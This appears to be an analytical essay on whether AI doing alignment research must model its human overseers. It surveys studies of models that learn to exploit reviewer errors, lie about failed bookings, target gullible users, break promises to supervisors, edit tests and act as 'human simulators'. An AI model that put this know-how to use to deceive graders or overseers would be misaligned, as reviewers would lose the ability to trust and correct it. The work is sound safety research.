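Suppose an overseer approves half of all reports and judges their quality correctly 90 percent of the time, whether they are good or bad. Let *Q* be a report's true quality and *Y* her verdict. *Q* and *Y* are then related like the input and output of a noisy line that flips one bit in ten, which *Foundations of information theory for coding theory* (2025) calls a binary symmetric channel. Before anyone looks at a report, the uncertainty about *Y* is 1 bit.

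Now suppose an expert can always tell how good a report is but knows nothing about the overseer's errors except how common they are. He predicts that she will approve the good reports and reject the bad ones, and he is wrong a tenth of the time. His remaining uncertainty is H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so without any model of her errors he has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the verdict, more than half of the 1 bit available.

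A system that knows the quality and can also predict every error has no uncertainty left. It gains the remaining 0.47 bits, all of which concern where the overseer goes wrong. If *M* stands for what the system knows about her, the gain is

I(*M*;*Y*|*Q*) = H(*Y*|*Q*) − H(*Y*|*Q*,*M*) = 0.47 − 0 = 0.47 bits

The expression on the left is the information that *M* gives about the verdict once the true quality is known.

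Partial knowledge of her habits can make her judgments much easier to predict. Suppose that a fifth of the reports are very long, regardless of quality. She skims these and judges them no better than a coin toss, but she never errs on the others, so she is still right 90 percent of the time overall. A system that knows each report's quality and knows that she skims long reports is uncertain only about that fifth, which leaves 0.2 bits. Knowing this one fact about her removes 0.27 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty, although the system still can't predict which long reports she will misjudge.

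Without conditioning on quality, the measure can mislead. Imagine a system that can't judge reports but has learned to imitate the overseer, and matches her verdict 90 percent of the time whatever the report's quality. Its output carries 0.53 bits of information about the verdict, the same as the expert's. But given the true quality, its output still carries about 0.21 bits, whereas the expert's carries none. *Thoughts on Human Models* raises the concern that using human models increases the mutual information between an AI's outputs and the human judgment meant to check them. As the example shows, honest expertise increases it too if the overseer is competent. Conditioning on *Q* removes the part that comes from expertise, much as Garg's floor removes what a probe could have learned from the text.

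So the argument depends on I(*M*;*Y*|*Q*), although this quantity has problems of its own. It counts the overseer's wrongful rejections as well as her wrongful approvals, but only the approvals let bad work through. It also requires somebody to know the work's true quality, which in alignment research is often what the review was meant to find out. If her errors were completely random, it would be zero for any system that had to predict them in advance, however much psychology the system knew.

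A deeper model of human overseers doesn't always contain more information about where their verdicts depart from the truth. A crude table showing that an overseer approves nearly everything on Friday afternoons could give an AI more of this information than a thorough knowledge of moral psychology. To defend the second premise, one has to show that alignment research requires this information.

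## Whether alignment problems are about human psychology

The argument's first premise, that alignment problems concern human values, judgment and psychology, sounds true almost by definition, since an AI can only be aligned with somebody. But a problem can be about people without requiring much knowledge of them. For example, someone who designs a ballot box has to know that voters want to keep their votes secret, but doesn't need to know how any of them will vote.

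### Why alignment seems to require psychology

Developers often tell an AI what to do with a reward function, which scores each thing it might do in each situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes misalignment as a difference between this function and what people value. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. The paper calls such mistakes "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", because nobody can list every situation in advance and say what people would want in it. A program that understood why people hold races would presumably have tried to finish the boat race.

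Asking people what they want isn't enough, because their answers may differ from what they would say on reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests treating the right answer as the one a person would give without biases, with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it, which requires deciding which parts of a person's thinking are errors. The paper warns, quoting Sugden, that a human is not a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If so, researchers can't find a person's values just by removing their mistakes.

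Some methods of overseeing AI depend on psychology even more directly. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that the most convincing arguments lead to true answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that debate would help strong judges reach conclusions they couldn't have reached alone, but would teach the debaters to exploit the biases of weak judges. Testing this requires experiments on people, which no theorem about the debaters could replace.

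Even people who see advantages in keeping an AI from understanding minds admit that doing so would have drawbacks. Arbital calls it "a very severe restriction" that would block several obvious ways to make progress on value identification, the problem of working out what people want an AI to pursue. It would block them even for an AI that only carries out limited tasks on command. This admission is good evidence for the first premise because the same entry treats the restriction as one of the few that might make an AI safer and still leave it useful. But the admission covers only the obvious ways to make progress, and mainly on one problem.

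### Trying to do what the operator wants

One reply is that value identification is not the central problem of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, *H*, if it is trying to do what *H* wants it to do. He called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with AXRP. If an AI buys apples because it thinks *H* likes them, but *H* prefers oranges, Christiano would still call it aligned, because it was trying to do what *H* wants. An AI that knew everything about *H* would make fewer mistakes, but it would not be more aligned.

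On this definition, knowing *H*'s wishes is part of an AI's competence rather than its alignment. Alignment research has to work out how to make an AI try to do what its operator wants, but the operator determines what that is. An AI could do this research without knowing whether *H* likes apples, much as an engineer can design a telephone without knowing what people will say on it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about ethics. He thinks solving alignment requires AIs that can do ethics as well as humans can, but he isn't sure that building them requires much progress in ethics, just as automating physics doesn't require much progress in physics.

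Under this definition, somebody still has to find out what *H* wants. Christiano says an aligned AI would try to find out, including by deciding when to ask. He thinks the problems his definition leaves out are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. The distinction matters for the first premise, which concerns what an AI must know to do alignment research. If the finished AI can learn its operator's wishes later, the AI that helped design it didn't need to know them.

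However, the machinery and the content don't separate completely. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. Someone may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, and an AI that defers to him needs some way to decide which wish counts. But a researcher could make progress on this question about what wanting is without knowing what any particular person wants. "Trying" also raises psychological questions, but they are about the AI. Evolution optimized people for reproductive fitness, yet most people aren't trying to maximize it, so training an AI toward an objective doesn't guarantee that it is trying to achieve it.

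### What the theory of contracts leaves open

If the operator can be a variable in the definition, perhaps a general theory of alignment could treat people as variables throughout. Economists already have a theory like this for contracts. It describes a principal who hires an agent and represents what each wants with a mathematical function that could describe almost anyone's preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so it may be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay her by her students' test scores. To see why, suppose a teacher has ten hours, spends *x* of them preparing students for tests, and spends the rest teaching them to solve problems creatively. Suppose also that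 both she and the school value the result at *x*(10 − *x*), which is highest when she divides her time equally. If the school adds a bonus worth *b* to her for each hour of test preparation, she will choose *x* to maximize

*x*(10 − *x*) + *bx*

which gives *x* = 5 + *b*/2. With a bonus of 4, she spends seven hours on test preparation, and the value to the school falls from 25 to 21. Another teacher would have a different formula. But as long as each further hour of test preparation satisfies her less than the one before, the bonus will push her in the same direction.

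The result therefore requires very little knowledge of the teacher, and it also applies to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, which is fairly easy to reward for arriving quickly but hard to reward for accommodating other drivers, so its developers may have to weaken the reward for speed.

But real contracts work only because the parties know a lot about people. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if there's a hurricane. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase that appears in her path, because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI needs something like the worker's ability to predict what a community will condemn. *Societal Alignment Frameworks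 Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the analogy to language models and agrees that complete contracts are infeasible in practice for AI systems.

This supports the first premise less than it seems to, because the AI that does the research doesn't have to be the AI that carries the boxes. The AI researcher needs to find a method by which the robot can learn what it needs to know about people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the robot to be able to read a community's norms "whatever its content", rather than have developers build in a particular community's norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. The research itself therefore leaves the norms unspecified.

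Someone has to test the method by comparing the robot's predictions with what people actually condemn. An AI researcher that runs this test will see data about people, but it could leave the test to its human colleagues. Either way, the data would mostly be about a community. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that norms are patterns in a group and can't be reduced to any individual's preferences.

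### Making an object without side effects

How far alignment research can leave people out depends on what developers want the AI to do. Suppose they want it to make a steel bracket and change as little else as possible. Arbital's *AI alignment* lists this kind of "low impact" as an open problem. It also mentions the problem of building an AI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for a general definition of low impact that would keep even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world extensively.

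An AI meant to have a low impact needs a standard for which changes matter. Making a bracket warms the air and wears down a drill bit, and the AI has to treat these changes as less important than a broken vase. The laws of physics don't determine which changes matter more. For any change, we can imagine someone who would find it intolerable, so no action has a low impact by every possible standard. Developers therefore have to choose one, and they will base it on what people care about, even though the problem doesn't seem to involve people.

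However, they don't need to know much about people to do this. People with very different politics and religions agree that a vase matters more than slightly warmer air, so developers could write a good part of the standard by hand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give harder examples, such as boxes of medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, or a vase that the patients consider sacred. But developers could tell the AI to stop and ask in such cases, or have it make brackets in a sealed workshop with no vases. The AI would need to know something about what people value in their surroundings, but hardly anything about how they think.

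### Never manipulating the user

If developers tell an AI never to manipulate its user, the AI needs some concept of human agency, meaning what it is for a person to decide for herself, because manipulation bypasses or exploits someone's reasoning.

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, shows how much modeling a human overseer might involve. He imagines an aging billionaire deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, who asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look at them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better to give him a representative selection. But suppose he says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows that he also values flattery. Or suppose he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is badly wrong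 about what he was like then. In either case, it isn't clear which version of him the valet should serve.

Armstrong argues that banning a list of techniques won't prevent manipulation, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could use a pleasant conversation to lead a billionaire to the same decision that the banned techniques would produce. He concludes that, outside a few simple cases, an AI can avoid manipulating people only if it works out what they truly value. If he is right, preventing manipulation is almost as hard as value identification, and research on it can't treat the person as an unspecified variable.

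In the comments on Armstrong's post, Christiano suggested looking at what the AI is trying to achieve instead. He would object to an AI secretly trying to make him value something, however pleasant the conversation was. Rohin Shah gave an example in which the billionaire is choosing a charity and the AI gets him to focus on administrative costs. The AI is acting badly if it does this because it makes the charities easier for it to evaluate. If it does so because it has noticed how frugal he is, it may be acting well, although ideally it would tell him about the other options. The rule of judging an AI by its aim is the same for every user and does not specify what each would want.

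Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that an honest AI might overrate certain kinds of moral argument. In trying to explain those arguments clearly, it would also make them convincing, and the user could question it at length without finding anything wrong. Christiano accepted that this could happen but considered it a separate, lower-priority problem. His test requires less knowledge of people than Armstrong's, which is partly why it prevents less harm.

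*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally defines one such rule, which is to follow an overseer's instructions without influencing her inappropriately, and proves that it preserves human autonomy. A proof can represent the overseer by a symbol, but anyone who applies it to the valet still has to decide which ways of arranging the photos are inappropriate.

Manipulation may be impossible to define precisely. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on confused intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will rather than hers. But every decision has earlier causes, and the better an AI can predict a person, the less sense it makes to say that some of her decisions are her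 own. Byrnes guesses that no practically useful definition exists.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that a general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and would fail if the parts working on them kept overwriting each other's goals. Any such mind may therefore need some notion of non-manipulation, though the commenter admitted that this argument doesn't establish what the notion is. If the argument is correct, an AI might be able to learn what manipulation is without studying people. Byrnes's view implies that an AI would have to learn the concept from humans, because it belongs to human psychology. Language models may already have done so. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, another essay by Carlsmith, points out that pretraining plausibly gives them human concepts such as honesty early on, although an AI can understand a concept without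 being motivated by it.

How detailed the concept has to be depends mostly on how much the AI talks to people. Byrnes discusses a crude rule from Max Harms, which penalizes an AI for any difference between a user's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms acknowledges that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. The rule wouldn't work for a tutor, but it might be fine for an AI that makes brackets. An adviser needs a more detailed concept and knowledge of the person it is advising. The valet, for example, can't be sure he is presenting the albums fairly unless he knows that the billionaire only looks at the top few. So an AI may need knowledge of a particular person to follow a general rule against manipulation, even if the AI that helped write the rule needed none.

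### Human values and particular overseers

The first premise is therefore true of several important problems, but mostly in a sense that doesn't support the second premise, which is about the particular people who check the AI's work. The argument risks equivocating, because "understanding people" can mean knowing what people value in general or knowing how particular reviewers judge.

General knowledge of human psychology has some use in predicting overseers, who have ordinary human biases. If an AI found in research on debate that judges give too much weight to confident speakers, it could reasonably expect the same of the people reading its reports. General knowledge comes closest to knowledge of the AI's own overseers in this kind of research, because its subject is how people oversee AI.

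An AI doing alignment research might also need to model people in order to explain its results to them. Byrnes thinks the most important use for AGI is discovering important truths, especially about alignment, and explaining them to people. He doubts that the brain-like AGI he studies could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. The AGI would have to notice where the listener is confused and look for a better explanation.

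In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a way of studying AI in which a language model helps a person understand it through conversation, using a model of what she knows and where she is confused. They argue that without a model of the person, it would have to rely on luck or very long explanations. They also imagine an assistant, trained on a project's whole history including the developers' discussions, that would suggest ideas based on what each developer doesn't know. If those developers also check the assistant's work, its model of them is a model of its overseers.

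A model of its overseers can help an AI deceive them as well as teach them. If an AI knows that a reviewer misreads graphs with logarithmic scales, it can label the scale clearly or exploit the mistake. But not all research requires explanations tailored to the reader. Kim and colleagues contrast their conversational approach with "inspective" interpretability, which looks inside the network and often produces something everyone can examine, such as a list of influential training examples. They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive AI could mislead the person it is talking to.

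The gap also partly closes when the overseer is the operator. An AI researcher that is trying to do what *H* wants has to learn what that is, and *H* is often the person who reads its results. Arbital suggests something like this when it says an AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. This might work, since an AI could know what a programmer wants without knowing where she errs.

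### Carlsmith on dangerous topics

In an appendix to his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith asks whether such research would require AIs to engage with too many dangerous topics. He includes topics that Yudkowsky listed, such as human psychology and computer security, and adds "various possible galaxy-brained considerations", meaning elaborate reasoning that can reach very strange conclusions. People who worry about this usually compare alignment research with a narrower use of AI that might also reduce the danger, such as making humans better at research. In an interview Carlsmith cites, Yudkowsky describes an AI that would study genes and proteins to find a treatment that makes adults smarter, and would only need to understand biology. Yudkowsky thinks even this would probably kill everyone who tried it.

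Carlsmith concedes that the range of dangerous topics counts in favor of the narrower plans, but he thinks they have serious disadvantages. They generally require developers to hold back AI progress for a long time. Apart from whole brain emulation, they also produce human workers who, unlike AIs, can't run at high speed, be copied, or be easily inspected and modified.

Carlsmith also replies that the full safety benefit would require AIs that had never encountered these topics or the public debate about alignment, and that developers could get such AIs only by departing substantially from the usual pretraining on internet text. He grants that alignment research might make ordinary AIs engage with these topics substantially more, but he thinks the added risk is worth taking.

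The reply about pretraining is convincing about exposure, but reading about persuasion can be very different from spending months testing which arguments convince alignment researchers. Carlsmith mentions this extra engagement but doesn't estimate how much danger it adds, so his conclusion is more a judgment than an argument. His appendix also considers alignment research as a whole, although an AI that looks for circuits in a network would deal much less with psychology than one that studies how judges go wrong.

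Carlsmith's list of topics also leaves out who grades the work. An AI working on pure mathematics could learn a lot about its reviewers if they graded every proof by hand.

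## How human feedback teaches an AI about its overseers

Suppose a developer trains a model to write mathematical proofs, and a mathematician grades each proof out of ten. She is careful, but she rarely checks a step that begins with "clearly". Two of the model's proofs of the same theorem contain the same gap. The first covers the gap with "clearly" and gets a nine, while the second leaves it visible and gets a four. The training algorithm then makes the model slightly more likely to write proofs like the first. After many rounds, the model may write "clearly" wherever it has a gap, although nobody has told it anything about the mathematician.

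When a mathematician grades an AI's proofs, each grade is the quality of the proof plus her error, and the training algorithm receives only the sum. A point gained through her error therefore counts as much as a point gained through better mathematics. Random errors tend to cancel out over many proofs, but a predictable error rewards every proof that triggers it. A reward model trained on her grades can learn the error along with her standards. Training may improve the mathematics first, but once further improvement becomes hard, exploiting the error may be the easier way to gain points.

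A model that has learned to write "clearly" carries information about the mathematician, so it has a human model in the broad sense. But it may have no overseer model, because it may be unable to predict how she would grade anything else. One way to find out is to replace her with a colleague who closely reads steps marked "clearly", and to tell the model about the change. A model that has only learned a habit will keep writing "clearly", while one that predicts its grader will look for gaps that the colleague would miss. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for automated graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They point out that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing the reward process, so they test whether its behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

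The difference matters for the argument's third premise, that a deep model of the overseers lets an AI manipulate them. If overseers discover a habit that exploits one of their errors, they can correct for it, but an AI that can predict them could find another error to exploit.

### Feedback on results and feedback on process

How much an AI can learn about its graders depends partly on what they grade. Outcome-based feedback depends only on the result the AI produced, while process-based feedback also depends on how the AI reached it. If engineers build a bracket to the AI's design and measure the load at which it breaks, the AI can learn hardly anything about the engineers from their feedback. If a physicist reads the AI's reasoning and rewards the steps that seem sensible, the AI can also learn something about what she considers sensible.

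In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant discussed what an AI might learn about people through iterated amplification, a method in which people show an AI how to break hard questions into easier ones. He imagined that people had a core ability to solve differential equations that they couldn't write down as code. They might be able to teach the AI this ability without revealing much else about themselves. But in iterated amplification they also oversee the AI's work, and Garrabrant thought this oversight would put a lot of information about people into the AI even if the equations didn't.

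This argument changed Shah's mind. He said that if the correct way to judge a process depends on human judgment, then feedback on process will contain a lot of information about humans, and the AI will learn it. He guessed that for an AI doing physics, feedback on process might multiply the amount of information about humans by ten, a number he said he had made up. For an AI doing sales or marketing, it might add 1 percent.

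These guesses fit Shah's view that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. An AI that sells things has to understand customers no matter who trains it, so human feedback would add little to what it learns about people. In an earlier exchange, he expected an AI that designs transistors to learn mostly about transistors, or possibly about how people think about transistors, even with a person in the loop. Alignment research includes both tasks that require understanding people and tasks that mostly don't. If Shah is roughly right, the choice of feedback makes the largest relative difference for the tasks that otherwise require the least knowledge of people, such as finding circuits in a neural network.

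Outcome-based feedback can still teach an AI about people, because a person may judge the outcome. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion of a report and approves it is giving outcome-based feedback, and she can be wrong. Shah asked Garrabrant whether anything would change if a human replaced an automated trainer but gave identical feedback. Garrabrant thought it would not, except that the AI might be told or work out that a human was there. So a human grader teaches an AI about herself to the extent that her grades differ from those a perfect checker would give. Her grades have more chances to differ when she judges process, since there is often no checker for whether a line of reasoning is sensible.

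Without feedback on process, however, the AI would have to discover its own ways of reasoning, by something like evolution, and people might find them alien and hard to inspect. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from that of human models, and he wasn't sure which was worse.

### When passing a review stops being good evidence

Reviewers' approval is less informative when the AI has learned what errors they make. *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Ramana Kumar wrote up from Garrabrant's ideas in 2019, explains this with the example of an AI that designs a city's transit system. The developers first run it on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking design, with arguments and metrics to support it. According to the essay, whether they should now build the real system depends on whether the AI used human models.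 A design that looks good probably does so because it is good if the AI didn't use them, but if it did, the design may look good because the AI knows what people approve of.

For example, suppose 10 percent of the designs are good, and 90 percent of good designs and 10 percent of bad ones pass review. Of 1,000 designs, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are bad, and 90 of those pass too. So half of the designs that pass are good.

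Now suppose the AI has learned to make bad designs pass 80 percent of the time. The same 90 good designs pass, but so do 720 bad ones, and only 11 percent of the designs that pass are good. In general, if bad designs pass at a rate *b*,

P(good | pass) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9*b*)

When *b* is 0.1, passing review raises the probability that a design is good from 10 percent to 50 percent. When *b* is 0.8, passing raises it only to 11 percent, even though the reviewers recognize good designs just as well. At 0.9, passing would not change the probability at all.

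The same training may also make the AI better at designing transit systems. For half of the passing designs to be good when *b* is 0.8, about 47 percent of all designs would have to be good, rather than 10 percent. An improvement that large would make up for the damage to the review, but the developers could not learn from the review that it had happened. They would need another way to check designs, such as building a few of them.

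Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying for an exam. A student's score is good evidence of what she knows if she studied the material, but if she studied past exams, the same score would mostly show that she is good at passing exams. They call the remedy an independent audit, meaning a check the AI's training did not prepare it for.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that avoiding human models doesn't completely solve the problem. When reviewers reject a design, engineers change the AI and try again. If each attempt were independent, this would do no harm, and a design that passed would still have a 50 percent chance of being good. But engineers fix the faults that reviewers notice, so the faults that reviewers miss are more likely to survive. Because this pressure operates less often, Kumar and Garrabrant consider it weaker than the pressure within an AI that uses a model of people as it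 works.

Shah was not very impressed by the argument. He agreed that making audits less independent would increase the risk, but thought this mattered far less than choosing a good alignment method. He also argued that an AI must know something about people for the audit to make sense, since the audit checks whether its designs are what people want. That is true, but ordinary feedback rewards an AI for knowing both what people want and what they overlook, and only the second kind of knowledge raises *b*.

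### The human simulator and the direct translator

Developers might try to get around their reviewers' errors by asking the AI whether its own design is bad. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how human feedback could spoil this plan. In its example, an AI operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any series of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

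People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two quite different reporters would do well on those cases. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into terms people understand, so it answers that the diamond is gone whenever the predictor represents it as gone. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. If the camera shows a convincing fake, it answers that the diamond is safe.

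The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers in training as long as the people who label the training cases never make mistakes. But if, for example, 50 of 10,000 labels are wrong in ways that someone who knew the labelers could predict, the direct translator will disagree with those 50, while the human simulator can match all 10,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels then favors the human simulator, which models the labelers.

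Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would rule out the human simulator. For example, someone could tamper with the vault in a way other people would miss, then label the video herself. This would catch a reporter that predicts an ordinary observer, but not one that predicts an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people new tricks, but the AI in the vault might still use physics that neither the people nor their assistants understood. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data alone isn't enough in the worst case, and that developers also need a way to make training prefer the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

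Christiano and colleagues are analyzing the worst case, so they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They have therefore shown that feedback can produce a complete model of the overseer, but not that it usually does.

The human simulator also shows how an AI's model of its overseers can do harm even when the AI doesn't intend to manipulate them. If alignment researchers ask it whether a proposal has a flaw, it outputs the answer they would have reached on their own. This may be worse than having no reporter, because the researchers will take the answer as independent confirmation.

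Six months earlier, Christiano had considered preventing this by hiding information about people from the AI. If it couldn't predict what humans would say, it might have to answer honestly. He acknowledged that this would break his specific arguments for why honest answers are hard to get, but he didn't expect it to work well. Any realistic environment contains things people have made, which reveal how people think, and training an AI to answer people's questions may itself reveal how they understand the world. He was also uneasy about a safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. Checking whether the facts were still hidden would be difficult too. Developers could train a second network to extract information about humans from the first, but the second network might supply the answers itself. Christiano preferred methods that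 would work even if the AI had a good model of humans and of its own training.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The best-known experiment on whether human feedback teaches a model to mislead people is now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models on two tasks. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the experimenters could check whether what people approved was correct.

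For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against reward models based on human judgments. They didn't have enough judgments for programming, so they watched people check programs and found that these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers then rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, although each problem had 34 tests on average. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each question, and 10 students who knew how to program judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

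Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent on the reading task with one reward model, from 47 to 70 percent on the same task with the other, and from 30 to 48 percent for programs. When the experimenters rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

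Wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the tests people would write, which would be close to modeling their overseers. A simpler explanation is that a program that works on small, ordinary inputs will pass almost anybody's simple tests. Training had rewarded such programs, so the models didn't need to represent the evaluators.

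Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether the experiment showed even this much, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they think made the training unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. They suspect that these bugs explain a significant part of the results. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the percentages above are now weak evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary feedback training.

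### Learning which users to deceive

In a 2024 experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, models learned to treat different raters differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes how they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Depending on the conversation, the users wanted to get help with a personal problem, book a trip, get advice on a risky decision or discuss politics.

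Users couldn't see when a booking attempt had failed, and they tended to disapprove if the chatbot told them about the error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The experimenters then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Neither behavior requires a model of any particular user, because both work on anyone who can't see the error.

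The conversations about personal problems are more relevant to how an AI models its overseers. The experimenters made only 2 percent of the simulated users willing to approve of harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by descriptions that suggested whether a user was independent or overly reliant on the chatbot. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

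Training produces targeting partly because gullible users are rare. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 percent, so to get the highest ratings from both groups, it has to learn which kind of user is rating it. The targeting also made the problem harder to detect. With 2 percent of users gullible, the chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

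The chatbot's behavior depended on who the rater was, so it had learned more than a uniform habit of pleasing raters. But what it learned was far from a detailed model of its overseers. There were only two kinds of users, and training had shown the chatbot what each kind rewarded, so a rule as simple as "encourage people who sound dependent" could produce the result. In its written reasoning, the chatbot sometimes described manipulating a user for the user's own good, but Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Their experiment also had no real users, partly because running it on people might have been unethical.

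A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge a particular answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. With a user, it has the whole conversation to learn from. Alignment researchers who oversee an AI are more like users. There are few of them, they may work with the same system for months, and they tell it what they think of its results. If their reactions also determined its training, the AI would have both the information and the incentive to learn what each reviewer will accept.

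### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Williams and colleagues also gave the chatbot two versions of the same user that differed only in character traits, and it answered them differently. But training had already rewarded it for treating those two kinds of user differently. A stricter test is to give a model a new belief about what its grader rewards and see whether its behavior follows. To attempt this, Højmark and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what an automated grader rewards and what somebody else wants. In one set, for example, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and in another set this was reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then compared how the copies wrote code. If each copy used the style its documents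 said the grader rewarded, the copies were following their beliefs about the grader.

In early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. The experimenters therefore had to make the grader's and users' preferences conflict. They also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since models sometimes recognized this as a test. In one transcript they selected, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

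They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the documents described conflicting wishes of two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference between them changed comparatively little over the run. So greater responsiveness to documents about anyone's wishes does not fully explain the shift toward the grader.

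In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9 percent of the time. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

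Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. If the models had learned only that trick, documents about which loops a grader preferred should not have affected them much. But in one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. These results suggest that the training taught the models something more general about satisfying graders, though to very different degrees.

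This is much better evidence than the earlier experiments provided that a model can act on a representation of whoever scores its work. But the evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was less clear on some of them. Training a model on false documents might also change it in ways the experimenters didn't intend.

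The experiment has two larger gaps as evidence for the argument about overseers. First, the grader was an automated process, not a person. This is realistic, since AI systems and test programs now do much of the grading, but a model might treat a human reviewer differently. Second, the experimenters gave the model its beliefs about the grader, so they showed that a model is disposed to use such beliefs, but not that feedback had taught it accurate ones.

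Anthropic's 2026 reports on its own models, which Højmark and colleagues summarize, give evidence of what models learn about graders on their own. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could use the network's internal activity to distinguish training tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were hard to cheat on. Both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders became stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The model therefore seems to have used this representation to get higher scores, rather than acting merely from habit.

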